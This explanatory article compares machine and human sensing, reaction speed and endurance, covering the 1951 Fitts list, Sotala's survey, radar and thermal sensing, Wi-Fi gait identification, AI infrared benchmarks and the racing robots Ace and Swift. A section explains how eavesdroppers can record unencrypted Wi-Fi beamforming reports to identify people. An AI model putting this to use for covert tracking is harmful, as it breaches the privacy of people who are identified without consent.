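# Machine advantages in sensing, speed and endurance, and what they mean for human oversight

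## What advantages can machines have in sensing, speed and endurance?

An artificial agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, either in software or through a machine such as a car, a drone or a robot arm. Regardless of its intelligence, an agent can have three physical advantages over a person. It can detect signals that human senses miss, such as radar echoes, infrared radiation and ultrasound, it can compute and respond faster, and it can keep working without sleep. Engineers have built machines with each of these properties for decades. Combining these properties with software that chooses its own actions is newer, and the combination creates a problem for human oversight, which is people's ability to understand, check, correct and stop what a system does.

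A system can easily have one of these advantages without the others. A thermal camera on a fire lookout may detect heat that no eye could see, but take minutes to finish one sweep of the valley. A chess program calculates far faster than any player, though its only input is a simple list of moves. A household smoke alarm works day and night for years but does one simple thing. A small drone may have wide-ranging sensors and quick responses, but have to land after half an hour to recharge. Endurance in a machine therefore means freedom from sleep and boredom, although batteries still run down and parts wear out.

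### One cycle of sensing, deciding and acting

Any agent, human or artificial, works in a loop: it senses something, decides what to do, acts, and senses the result. The speed of this loop can mean three different things. Latency is the delay between an event and the response to it, such as the time between a customer ordering a coffee and receiving it. Throughput is the amount of work handled per unit of time, whatever the delay on each item, such as the number of coffees a café makes per hour. Serial speed is how fast a chain of steps runs when each step depends on the one before, as when a barista grinds the beans, brews the coffee and then adds the milk.

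Suppose a barista takes two minutes to make a drink, and so makes thirty an hour. Adding two more baristas with their own machines triples throughput to ninety drinks an hour, but serial speed is unchanged because each drink still takes two minutes. An urn that brews a hundred cups in half an hour has a higher throughput, two hundred cups an hour, but much worse latency, because someone who orders as the brew begins waits thirty minutes. Extra baristas do reduce latency when there is a queue. With one barista and five customers ahead of you, you wait twelve minutes for your drink, and more baristas would shorten that wait, but only a faster grinder or a faster barista could bring it below two minutes.

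Computers run into the same limit. Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, states it with Amdahl's law, a formula from 1967. If a fraction f of a job can run side by side on n processors, the whole job runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 90% of a job can run in parallel (f = 0.9), ten processors give a speed-up of about 5.3 and a thousand give about 9.9. The speed-up can't exceed 10, however many processors are used, because a tenth of the job still has to run in sequence. Sotala also cites the computer scientist John Gustafson's observation that, in practice, the parallel part of a problem grows as people add data while the serial part stays constant. More processors may then produce a larger or more detailed answer in the same time, but that is of little use to a system that has to act within a fixed fraction of a second.

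### What an unaided person can sense and do

The human eye typically detects light with wavelengths from 380 to 700 nanometres, according to NASA's *Visible Light*. The lower edge is partly a convention, and UNLV's *Visible band illustrated* starts the band at 400. Humans hear sounds from about 20 hertz (vibrations per second) to 20 kilohertz, according to *The Audible Spectrum* (Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick, 2001). Infants can hear slightly higher frequencies, but the average adult's upper limit is often closer to 15 to 17 kilohertz.

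Human senses cover a narrow range of signals but are very sensitive within it. Nave's *Sensitivity of Human Ear* points out that, within its band, the ear responds to pressure changes of less than a billionth of atmospheric pressure, and that at the threshold of hearing the air moves by about a tenth of the diameter of an atom. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), the American psychologist Paul Fitts noted that a person can see a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night, or a black wire a sixteenth of an inch thick against a clear sky at a quarter of a mile. A machine with "better senses" may therefore detect kinds of signal that people cannot detect at all, or it may detect fainter signals of a familiar kind, for which the human baseline is already very good.

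The usual baseline for speed is simple reaction time, the shortest time in which someone can respond to a stimulus when there is no choice to make. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, measured it in 1,469 New Zealand adults aged 18 to 65, who pressed a mouse button when a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The mean was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after subtracting about 18 for equipment delays (11 for the monitor and 7 for the mouse). By also subtracting each person's movement time, measured in a finger-tapping test, they estimated that people took about 131 milliseconds to detect the target. Detection time did not change with age, but total reaction time rose by about half a millisecond per year, mainly because older people moved more slowly. Averages in other large studies range from 233 to nearly 400 milliseconds, a spread that Woods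 and colleagues attribute partly to uncorrected computer delays.

These figures are minimums, because few jobs consist of pressing a button at an expected signal, and people take much longer to respond when they have to make sense of a situation. Fitts reported a 1947 experiment in which pilots were blindfolded and disoriented, then had to level the aircraft as soon as they could see again. They took an average of 1.35 seconds to begin a movement when they looked at the ground and 1.55 seconds when they looked at their instruments. These averages are six or seven times the corrected figure from Woods and colleagues, even though the pilots were trained and knew that something was coming. Any comparison between a machine's response and "human reaction time" should therefore specify which human task was measured.

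The need for sleep limits human endurance. An adult who sleeps seven or eight hours a night is awake for sixteen or seventeen, and cannot spend all of them on one task. People also lose attention before they need to sleep. Fitts, drawing on work by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, warned that people become inattentive and bored in jobs with long stretches of inactivity, and sometimes fall asleep. Psychologists call one part of this the vigilance decrement, in which a person becomes less likely to detect rare signals as a watch goes on.

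### Superhuman compared with whom?

Whether a machine is "superhuman" depends on which human it is compared with. A machine with a radar set or an ultrasonic microphone can detect signals that an unaided person cannot, but few people do serious work unaided. By 1951, radar operators on the ground were following an aircraft's direction and height during its approach and telling the pilot which heading and rate of descent to fly. An agent with the same radar has no advantage over that operator in what it can sense, because the display turns an imperceptible signal into one that a person can see. The agent may still be faster, since the operator has to look at the screen, understand it and speak.

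A team can offset more of a machine's advantages than one person can. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working forty-hour weeks, not counting holidays. Five people can therefore cancel most of a machine's advantage in endurance, but this requires four more salaries and handovers between shifts. A large enough team can also match a machine's throughput. Fitts thought that a person doing demanding mental work is essentially a "one-channel computer", and that the only way around this limit was to add more people.

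Sotala points out that organisations gain parallel speed as they add members, but not serial speed, so extra people do not make a single chain of thought run faster. Low latency and high serial speed are therefore the machine's most lasting advantages over a well-equipped team working in shifts. Whether the team can match the other advantages depends largely on cost. Hardly anyone can pay five people to watch each camera in a building, so in practice the alternative to a machine is often that nobody watches.

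### From Fitts's list to Sotala's survey

Researchers compared people and machines in this way long before AI agents existed. Fitts and nine other psychologists wrote the 1951 report for the Air Navigation Development Board, an American government body planning the future of air traffic control. They wanted to know which jobs in the system should go to people and which to machines, and answered with eleven short statements that became known as the Fitts list.

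| Ability in the 1951 list | Who does it better | Which advantage it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting small amounts of light or sound | People | Senses |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | People | Senses |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | People | None of the three |
| Storing much information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | People | None of the three |
| Reasoning inductively | People | None of the three |
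| Exercising judgement | People | None of the three |
| Responding quickly to control signals, with great force and precision | Machines | Speed (latency) |
| Doing repetitive, routine tasks | Machines | Endurance |
| Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely | Machines | None of the three |
| Reasoning deductively, including computation | Machines | Speed (computation) |
| Doing many different things at once | Machines | Speed (throughput) |

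Three of the five items on the machines' side of the list are about speed. Endurance is only implied, in that Fitts explained in the accompanying text that machines excel at routine work partly because they do not become bored and inattentive. Both items about the senses are on the human side. Fitts knew that machines could respond to energy outside the wavelengths that eyes and ears detect, but he mentioned this in only one sentence and left it out of the list. The omission is understandable because the report was about controllers who already had radar screens.

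Fitts also warned that nobody could foresee what machines people would later build, and opinion has since shifted. De Winter and Hancock (2015), in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, put the eleven statements to 249 engineering students and 2,948 online respondents from 103 countries. Respondents considered machines better at detection, perception and long-term memory, all of which Fitts had credited to people. The survey measured what people believe about machines, not how well machines perform. Ergonomics specialists still dispute the list. De Winter and Eisma (2025), in *Ergonomics and human factors*, describe the report behind it as "more often critiqued than read" and complain that some specialists reject the list by reflex.

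Sotala's 2012 survey covers digital minds, meaning minds that run on a computer, whether copied from a human brain or designed from scratch. No such mind existed when he wrote, so the advantages he describes are hypothetical. He sorts them into four groups. Hardware advantages come from more processing power and memory. Self-improvement advantages come from a mind's ability to rewrite its own algorithms, add new mental modules or change its motivation. Co-operative advantages include copying, better communication and the transfer of skills. The last group consists of human handicaps, such as biased reasoning, that a digital mind might not have.

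Speed comes first in this scheme. Sotala suggests that a mind with twice the serial power of a human brain would experience two seconds for each of ours, and that even a 10% lead would give it more than an extra month every year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a similar argument based on the speed of electronic components. The scheme places endurance under motivation. A mind might be designed without boredom, and the owner of a copied human mind could replace it when it got tired with a snapshot taken while it was rested.

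Sotala's short passage on the senses describes a new sensory modality, or kind of sensory input, as a module that extracts stable features from some kind of data, the way human vision recognises a blue object as blue under yellow or red light. His example, taken from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a sense for computer code that would recognise two differently written programs as the same procedure. Sotala does not discuss radar or infrared, but his account adds to Fitts's one sentence about wavelengths, because an infrared sense needs both a detector and the processing that turns its readings into objects. Both Fitts and Sotala give the range of the senses much less attention than speed.

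### People in the loop and on the loop

Each advantage makes oversight harder in a different way. Speed gives people less time to step in. Endurance, combined with high throughput, increases the amount of work that someone ought to review. When a machine can sense things that people can't, they may be unable to check what it reports.

People commonly oversee such a system in one of two ways. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. Amazon reportedly does this by requiring senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as when someone monitors an automated trading system with a stop button at hand. Waiting for approval gives up some of the system's speed, whereas on-the-loop oversight keeps that speed but depends on the person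 noticing trouble in time.

Fitts drew an early version of this distinction when he set out four possible degrees of human involvement in air traffic control: fully automatic control, automatic control with a human monitor, semi-automatic control in which people perform certain critical functions, and control by people with better displays and computers to help them. He distrusted the second, which would now be called having a human on the loop. He argued that a controller cannot take over sensibly in an emergency without understanding the traffic at that moment and shortly before, and that passive monitoring is among the worst ways of keeping someone alert enough to have that understanding.

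Machine speed makes oversight difficult even with a person in the loop. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column published under that title in The Straits Times, gives the example of military targeting, where software can cut the time between finding a target and striking it from hours to minutes or even seconds. A person may still give the final approval, but it is doubtful how much control that gives them at such a pace.

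Fitts proposed instead that "in general machines should monitor humans", with equipment that would make it impossible for anyone to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, expected readers to object and wrote in the foreword that research could settle the question.

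## What can sensors beyond the human range detect?

Passive sensors, such as thermal cameras, pick up energy that objects already emit or reflect. Active sensors, such as radar, send out a signal and measure what comes back. They supply their own illumination, so they work in complete darkness, but they need more power, and anyone with a suitable receiver can detect them.

### Radar, lidar and ultrasound

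Radar, lidar and ultrasonic sensors can all measure distance by timing an echo. If a signal travels at speed v and its echo arrives after a time t, the distance to the object is

d = vt / 2

Radar, lidar and ultrasonic sensors measure distance by timing an echo. The distance is the signal's speed multiplied by the echo time, divided by two because the signal travels out and back. Radar sends radio waves and lidar sends laser light, both of which travel at about 300,000 kilometres per second. Ultrasonic sensors send sound above 20 kilohertz, the upper limit of human hearing, and sound travels at only about 343 metres per second in air. A lidar echo from 100 metres away returns in about 0.67 microseconds (millionths of a second), while an ultrasonic echo from 5 metres away takes about 29 milliseconds, more than 40,000 times as long.

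How well a radar can separate two objects at similar distances depends on its bandwidth B, the range of frequencies it transmits. A signal with bandwidth B can't have details much shorter than 1/B seconds, so two echoes that arrive closer together than that merge into one. Moving an object one metre further away adds two metres to the round trip, which makes the smallest separation that the radar can resolve

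ΔR = c / (2B)

where c is the speed of light. A bandwidth of 1 gigahertz (a billion hertz) gives 15 centimetres, and 4 gigahertz gives just under 4 centimetres. This limit only concerns telling two objects apart. A radar can measure the distance to a single isolated object more precisely.

Radar also measures speed directly. Waves that bounce off an approaching object return at a slightly higher frequency, which is called the Doppler effect. For a 77-gigahertz car radar, each metre per second of approach raises the frequency by about 513 hertz. A person has to judge speed from how quickly the object seems to grow, which is hard when it is far away. Radar keeps working in fog and smoke because its waves, about 4 millimetres long at this frequency, are hundreds of times larger than a typical fog droplet. They also pass through clothing and plasterboard.

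Radar is much worse at measuring direction. A beam spreads by an angle of roughly its wavelength divided by the antenna's width, so 4-millimetre waves from a 10-centimetre antenna cover a patch about 4 metres wide at 100 metres. A pedestrian beside a parked car may fall in the same patch as the car, whose echo is far stronger. The echo's strength falls with the fourth power of the range, so an object twice as far away returns a sixteenth as much. Flat metal surfaces can also deflect the beam away from the receiver, as on a stealth aircraft, or bounce it so that an object appears where there is none.

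Lidar largely solves the problem of direction. Its light has a wavelength of about a thousandth of a millimetre, so a small lens can produce a very narrow beam. A beam that spreads by a tenth of a degree is only 17 centimetres wide at 100 metres. A lidar sweeps such beams across a scene to build a "point cloud", a set of measured positions that shows the shape of everything in view, by day or night. People have to infer distances from perspective and from the small difference between their two eyes' views, which becomes too slight to use at long range.

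Lidar's short wavelength also causes its main weakness. Fog, rain and dust scatter laser light much as they scatter visible light, so lidar loses range in roughly the same conditions that make it hard for a driver to see. Black paint reflects little light, glass lets most of it through, and a mirror reflects it away from the sensor. These limits and the sensor's price are part of why carmakers disagree about whether to use lidar alongside cameras.

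Ultrasound suits shorter distances. A pane of glass that a lidar misses gives a clear ultrasonic echo, because sound reflects off a hard surface even when it is transparent. Ultrasonic microphones can pick up bat calls, or the hiss of a gas leak that people cannot hear. In the body, where sound travels well, scanners operating at several million hertz produce images of organs and unborn babies.

In air, however, ultrasound is slow and fades within metres. A sensor that waits 29 milliseconds for each echo can take only about 34 readings a second, and a car at motorway speed (30 metres per second) moves nearly 90 centimetres during each wait. The speed of sound also changes by about 0.6 metres per second for each degree Celsius, so a sensor not corrected for a change of 20 degrees would measure a distance of 5 metres wrongly by about 17 centimetres. Soft materials such as coats and curtains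 absorb much of the sound, and a smooth wall at an angle reflects it away.

### Thermal cameras and event cameras

Every object radiates energy according to its temperature. Wien's law gives the wavelength at which this radiation is strongest, in micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), as

λ = 2,898 / T

where T is the temperature in kelvin, a scale that starts at absolute zero. The surface of the Sun, at about 5,800 kelvin, radiates most strongly near 0.5 micrometres, in the middle of the visible range. A body near 300 kelvin (27 °C) does so near 10 micrometres, about fourteen times the longest wavelength that people can see. Thermal cameras detect this long-wave infrared radiation. The total power rises with the fourth power of the temperature, so skin at 34 °C radiates about 20% more than a similar patch of wall at 20 °C. This is enough for a thermal camera to pick out a person in total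 darkness, or show a handprint on a table seconds after the hand has gone.

Thermal cameras fail when everything is at the same temperature. On a hot afternoon, a wall may be as warm as the person in front of it, which makes the two difficult to tell apart. Ordinary window glass blocks the infrared radiation that thermal cameras detect, so a camera pointed at a window shows the temperature of the glass and a faint reflection, but not a person behind it. Polished metal emits little of this radiation and mostly reflects what comes from its surroundings.

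People often use "infrared" and "thermal" loosely for two different technologies. *MultiGait* (Todt, Dissert and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of people walking past eight types of sensor, includes recordings from both. Its near-infrared cameras were webcams with a changed filter, and they needed 850-nanometre spotlights because near-infrared light mostly reflects off people, as visible light does. Such a camera works as night vision but doesn't measure body temperature.

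Unlike all of these, an event camera usually detects ordinary visible light, but it records changes with much finer timing than a standard video camera. A standard camera records a whole picture perhaps thirty times a second, and a ball at 20 metres per second moves 67 centimetres between pictures. Each pixel in an event camera works independently and sends a signal only when its brightness has changed by a set proportion since its last signal. Each signal, called an "event", records the pixel's position, the time to within microseconds, and whether the pixel became brighter or darker. The same ball moves only 2 millimetres in a tenth of a millisecond, so the camera can follow it almost continuously, which makes these cameras useful for robots that play fast ball games.

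An event camera works well in scenes that are partly bright and partly dark, such as the mouth of a tunnel, because each pixel responds to proportional changes in brightness. But when neither the camera nor the scene is moving, it produces almost no output, so a person who stops moving can disappear from the data. Flickering lamps trigger large numbers of events.

Most sensors that work outside the visible range produce far less data than a video camera. The figures below are for the equipment in *MultiGait*, with pixels per second calculated from the resolution and frame rate that Todt and colleagues list.

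| Sensor | Resolution and frame rate | Readings per second |
|---|---|---|
| Colour video | 1920 × 1080, 30 frames a second | 62 million pixels |
| Depth camera | 640 × 576, 30 frames a second | 11 million pixels |
| Near-infrared camera | 1280 × 720, 10 frames a second | 9 million pixels |
| Thermal camera | 320 × 240, 23 frames a second | 1.8 million pixels |
| Lidar | – | About 45,000 points |
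| Radar | – | About 250 points |

A radar point may include a distance and a speed, while a pixel records only colour, so the two readings aren't equivalent. Even so, a radar that returns 250 points a second can't show a face or the words on a road sign, and a machine that relied on it alone would be worse off than a person with ordinary eyesight.

### Combining several sensors

Since each sensor fails in different conditions, engineers often combine several into one estimate, a technique known as sensor fusion. The simplest version is a weighted average in which each reading counts in proportion to its reliability. If two sensors measure the same distance as x₁ and x₂, with typical errors (standard deviations) of σ₁ and σ₂, the combined estimate is

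x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

and its typical error is

σ = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Inverse-variance weighting weights each sensor's reading by 1/σ², where σ is the sensor's typical error and σ² is the variance. Suppose one sensor puts a car 50 metres away with a typical error of 2 metres, and another puts it 53 metres away with a typical error of 0.5 metres. The second sensor's error is a quarter the size of the first's, so its reading gets sixteen times the weight. The combined estimate is 52.8 metres, with a typical error of about 0.49 metres.

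That is only 3% better than the second sensor alone, so adding a poor sensor to a good one improves precision very little. Combining two equally good sensors helps more. If each had an error of 0.5 metres, the combined error would be 0.35 metres.

Both results depend on the errors being independent, so that when one sensor reads too high, the other is no more likely to do so. If the same cause pushes both readings in the same direction, such as a bent bracket that holds both sensors, averaging can't remove the shared error. With perfectly correlated errors, the weights in the example would give a typical error of 0.59 metres, which is worse than ignoring the first sensor. Even a correlation of about 0.13 would cancel the benefit. The formula would still give 0.49 metres, so the system would also underestimate its error.

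Fusion is more valuable when the sensors measure different things. At 100 metres, the radar described above can place an object to within 15 centimetres in distance but only 4 metres from side to side. A camera with a resolution of a tenth of a degree can place it to within 17 centimetres from side to side but can only roughly estimate its distance. Together they locate it well in both directions. Fusion also provides a backup, since a car with both radar and lidar can still use the radar to measure distance in fog. A lidar and a camera are less useful as backups for each other in fog, because it scatters the light both depend on.

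The software must also determine whether two readings come from the same object. If the radar detects a lamp post and the camera detects a pedestrian a few metres in front of it, averaging the two distances gives a point where there is neither.

### Recognising people by Wi-Fi

Wi-Fi uses radio waves, so a Wi-Fi network can work like a crude radar. A person who walks across a room absorbs, reflects and scatters the waves passing between the router and connected devices. The devices already measure these disturbances to maintain a good connection.

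*BFId* (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2025) tested whether these measurements could identify people. It used beamforming, a feature that lets a router steer its signal towards each device. The router first sends a test signal with a known pattern. Each device compares the signal it receives with that pattern, compresses the differences into a set of angles, and broadcasts them to the router. These reports are unencrypted, so anyone within range can record them with an ordinary Wi-Fi card, without the network's password. An older method uses channel state information, the fuller measurements from which devices calculate the reports. It requires modified firmware, and fewer than 6% of Wi-Fi devices in use support it, according to research cited in *BFId*.

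The researchers recorded 197 people walking through a laboratory at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) and obtained usable beamforming reports for 161 of them. Each person made forty normal walks, and an average walk produced about forty reports of 740 numbers each. The researchers trained a simple neural network on 80% of the walks, labelled with the walker's identity. On the other 20%, it identified the walker correctly 99.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% for random guessing. Accuracy was only slightly lower for a receiver in the neighbouring room. The same type of network reached 82.4% with channel state information from 170 people. The researchers had expected this information to work better because it is fuller than the compressed beamforming reports, and they suggest that the compression may remove noise.

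A network like this might recognise the state of the room at a particular time of day instead of the person in it. To check, the researchers also recorded the empty room before each participant came in, and tested whether the network could match these recordings to the people who were there just before or after. It succeeded only 2.34% of the time, even with two guesses, which is good evidence that the signal came from the walkers themselves.

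The 99.5% figure comes from quite favourable conditions. The participants were mostly students, with an average age of 23, and had agreed not to wear baggy clothes, skirts or heels. The network always had to choose one of the people it had trained on, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could recognise that someone was a stranger. Accuracy also depended on the position of the devices. When the researchers trained the network on data from one receiver position and tested it on data from the others, accuracy fell below 5%. Between the two closest positions, which differed mainly in height, the best result was a little over 25%.

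Each person also did all their walks in a single visit. The same group's later *MultiGait* study recorded 199 people with Wi-Fi and six other types of sensor, and invited some of them back. About a third came for a second session and 14% for a third. Todt and colleagues report that existing recognition methods generalise poorly from one session to another, so the 2025 figure probably overstates how well Wi-Fi could recognise somebody on a different day. They also found a considerable risk that people could be identified by sensors often assumed to be good for privacy. Sellers and researchers have proposed replacing video in public places with thermal cameras, lidar and radar because these don't record a recognisable face, but they can still be used to identify people by the way they walk.

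The university's press release, KIT's *The Spy Who Came in from the WiFi* (2025), states that a café's Wi-Fi network is enough to identify a passer-by who carries no phone. This claim goes further than the experiment. An eavesdropper would need earlier labelled recordings of that person from a similar position. *BFId* also tested one walker at a time, whereas a café has several people moving around, and their reflections mix together in the signal. *Why Commodity WiFi Sensors Fail at Multi-Person Gait Identification* (2026) compared six mathematical methods for separating the signals of up to ten people, using cheap ESP32 chips, and concluded that such sensors fail to identify people by gait when several are present.

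Detecting what someone is doing may carry over to new people more easily than detecting who they are. *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback* (2026) describes BeamLens, a system that uses the same unencrypted reports to sense how people move. Its accuracy fell only from 90.2% to 87.2% when its developers tested it on people whose data they had left out of the training. But that experiment included only eight people, so it is weak evidence of how well the system would work with the variety of bodies in a real building.

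### Can general AI models use these signals?

According to Sotala, a new sense needs processing as well as a detector. Engineers have usually built this processing separately for each sensor, as in the Wi-Fi experiments. A multimodal model, a general AI model that takes in images or sound as well as text, might make separate processing unnecessary if it could apply what it learned from ordinary pictures to infrared or radar.

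*ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on about 55,000 questions about thermal images. The easiest tasks were to say whether an image was thermal, count the people in it, and read the colour scale at its edge. The harder ones were to compare the temperatures of people's foreheads, noses and chests and to estimate temperatures in degrees. The table below shows some of the results for the harder tasks. Gemini 3 Pro is a general model that Google released in late 2025, and ChartGemma is a small model for reading charts. The last column shows results for a small version of the open model Qwen-VL 2.5 after extra training on thermal images.

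| Task | People | Gemini 3 Pro | ChartGemma | Qwen-VL 2.5 with thermal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two people's temperatures (chance is 50%) | 84% | 74% | 46% | 58% |
| Rank the body parts of one person (chance is 17%) | 54% | 61% | 36% | 56% |
| Estimate the temperature at a marked point | 2.73 °C error | 1.86 °C error | 3.84 °C error | 1.55 °C error |
| Estimate the temperature of a body part from 6 feet | 1.20 °C error | 0.74 °C error | 1.02 °C error | 0.49 °C error |

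Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that models "consistently fail" at reasoning about temperature, which is true of many of the models they tested but not of Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the failing models answered with a normal body temperature of about 37 °C regardless of the image, while Gemini 3 Pro beat people on three of the four tasks in the table.

The last row should be treated as weak evidence, however, because ChartGemma also beat people at that task even though it did no better than chance at telling thermal images from ordinary ones. The temperature of a clothed chest or a forehead doesn't vary much, so a model can get close by always giving a typical answer. The temperature at a marked point is harder to guess, and on that task Gemini 3 Pro did better than people while ChartGemma did worse. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest general model, therefore did seem to read temperatures from the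 images, but it was still worse than people at comparing two individuals.

A second benchmark, *IF-Bench* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025), covers a wider range of infrared scenes. It tested more than 40 models on 680 multiple-choice questions about 499 infrared images. The researchers asked each question eight times, in English and Chinese and with the four options in different orders, so that a model couldn't do well by favouring one letter. The best model, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Vision-1.6, scored 84.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.0%. Most of the stronger models scored above 90% on questions about the type of scene. None scored much above 70% on counting objects or describing their relative positions.

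These scores may overstate how well models understand infrared images. An infrared picture of a road still shows its outline, so a model can answer many of the questions by recognising shapes it knows from ordinary photographs. Another AI model wrote most of the questions, although people then checked and corrected them. An experiment with a small Qwen model supports the idea that recognising shapes and reading heat are separate skills. When Zhang and colleagues used image-editing software to turn the infrared pictures into ordinary-looking colour ones, the model improved at counting and at recognising actions, but its score on identifying hot and cold areas fell from 58.9% to 50.0%. Giving it both versions with a short explanation of infrared raised its overall score from 71.1% to 74.2%, but the largest model they tried this with gained less than one point.

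*IRGPT* (2025), which presents a model built for infrared, warns that treating infrared images as visible ones leads to severe hallucinations, in which a model describes things that aren't there. The *IF-Bench* scores suggest that this is now less of a problem for large models and everyday scenes, but that many errors remain in the details.

General models do much worse with signals that don't come as pictures. In *Beyond Omni*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a model called UniSense that takes in eight further kinds of input, including depth, thermal images, radar, touch and smell. They started from an existing language model and left its main parameters unchanged. They first trained new components to convert each signal into a form the model could use, by matching sensor readings with written descriptions, and then added small sets of extra parameters for each type of sensor.

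UniSense correctly answered 65.2% of questions about human actions from radar data recorded in surroundings it had not been trained on. The best of four general models scored 24.0%, and a specialised model scored 61.4%. The pattern was similar for the motion sensors found in phones. On one dataset of everyday activities, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 7 out of 100 and UniSense 97, on a measure that penalises both missed activities and false alarms. The gap was far smaller for depth data, which can be drawn as a greyscale picture, with GPT-4o scoring 68.1 on a combined measure and UniSense 70.1.

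GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the general models in the radar test are also old, so these gaps don't show how the best current models would do. They do suggest that a general model needs specific training to use radar or motion data, but not when someone has already turned the signal into an image. Fusion also helped UniSense, whose score for answering questions about indoor scenes rose from 74.3 with a point cloud alone to 99.6 with ordinary images added. The score is based on how closely its answers matched those written by people.

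### Can't people carry the same instruments?

A suitable display or speaker lets people see or hear most of these signals, as it did for radar operators in 1951. Firefighters carry thermal cameras to find people in smoke, and ecologists use detectors that lower bat calls to an audible pitch.

Instruments have drawbacks for the person who uses them. Night-vision goggles typically show a circle about 40 degrees across, much narrower than the normal field of view, and looking at a screen takes a person's eyes off the room. A machine can add a sensor without giving up another. *MultiGait* recorded 32 streams of data at once, from eight types of sensor in four positions, synchronised to within milliseconds. A program can compare all of them at every moment, whereas a person watching 32 screens can follow only a few.

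Converting a signal for human use also discards part of it. Suppose a thermal camera covers temperatures from −20 to 120 °C and displays them in 256 shades. Each shade spans about half a degree, but a good detector can register differences of about a twentieth of a degree. The user can narrow the displayed range to see finer differences, but loses everything hotter or colder. Software that works with the raw measurements can use both the full range and the fine detail.

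There is no obvious way to display some signals usefully. The *MultiGait* paper prints sample images from six of its sensors but none from its two kinds of Wi-Fi data. Each beamforming report in the earlier experiment consisted of 740 angles, and Todt and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly how a person's walk affects the angles. If a designer plotted them on a screen, nobody would know what to look for. The neural network found a pattern only by training on thousands of labelled walks.

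Only systems that take in the raw data have this advantage, and many general models don't take it in. *ThermEval* tested models on the same kind of false-colour pictures that people look at, partly because public datasets rarely include the original temperature readings. A general model given only these pictures gets roughly the same information from a thermal camera as a person looking at its screen.

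Another version of the objection is that people could carry the trained software too. A security guard could have a tablet that displays the name of each person the Wi-Fi system recognises. The guard would then have as much information as the machine about who was in the building, but could not see the resemblance for themselves.

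## How much does a faster reaction help in physical tasks?

The value of a quick reaction depends on how far things move during a slow one. An object travelling at speed v covers a distance

d = vt

during a delay of t. A hard table tennis shot travels at about 20 metres per second. According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), the company's table tennis robot, Ace, has a total delay of 20.2 milliseconds, compared with roughly 230 for elite players. The ball moves 0.4 metres in the robot's response time and 4.6 metres in the player's, and the table is only 2.74 metres long.

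Air resistance shortens the second distance. *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026), the Nature paper on Ace, gives the drag figures for its ball simulation. With those figures, and ignoring the bounce, a ball hit at 20 metres per second travels about 3.5 metres in 230 milliseconds. A player who waited to see the shot would still be motionless when the ball passed the end of the table. Each extra metre a player stands back gives them roughly 80 milliseconds more, but players mostly cope by anticipating the shot. They watch the opponent's stance and swing, and start to move before the ball leaves the racket.

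The 230 milliseconds for elite players is almost the same as the uncorrected average Woods and colleagues found for ordinary adults pressing a mouse button. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that little of elite players' skill comes from unusually fast reactions.

Many AI systems are far slower than either. In *LOLPlay* (2026), a benchmark in which general-purpose models play the video game League of Legends from images of the screen, the average response took 6.5 seconds, including network delays. A ball moving at a constant 20 metres per second would travel 130 metres in that time. The fast systems in this section instead run small neural networks trained for a single task.

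### Swift against three champions

Drone racers fly small four-rotor aircraft through a series of gates at more than 100 kilometres per hour, watching video from the drone's camera through headsets. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, describe Swift, a system that flew such a drone using only the sensors and computer on board. They trained it in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards. They rewarded Swift for moving towards the next gate and keeping it in view, and penalised it for crashing.

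This training took 50 minutes on one workstation, but the simulator did not match reality closely enough. So the researchers recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, measured how the drone's movements and sensor readings differed from the simulated ones, and trained Swift further with those errors included. In later simulated tests with realistic errors, three other methods that lacked this data could not complete a single lap.

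Swift then raced three national or international champions, Alex Vanover, Thomas Bitmatta and Marvin Schaepper, who had a week to practise on the track. Their drones had the same weight, shape and motors as Swift's. Swift won five of nine races against Vanover, four of seven against Bitmatta and six of nine against Schaepper, or 15 of 25 in total.

These wins alone are weak evidence that Swift was the better racer. If the two sides were equally good, Swift would still win at least 15 of 25 races about a fifth of the time. The race and lap times are stronger evidence, because Swift's fastest race was half a second quicker than any pilot's, and its laps were faster on average and varied less.

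Kaufmann and colleagues list two advantages that Swift had over the pilots. It took 40 milliseconds to act on what it sensed, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots. It also had an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation much as the inner ear does, whereas a pilot sitting beside the track cannot feel the drone move.

Swift also had handicaps. Its camera took 30 pictures a second and the pilots' cameras took 120, so at 22 metres per second Swift's drone moved 73 centimetres between pictures and a pilot's moved 18. Swift could also fail if the lighting changed. Its developers had not trained it to recover from a crash, while pilots could hit something at full speed and keep flying if the drone still worked.

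The benefit of Swift's shorter delay is easiest to measure at the start of the race. On average, Swift took off 120 milliseconds before the pilots. If it had the same head start in its fastest race, that would account for about a quarter of its half-second lead.

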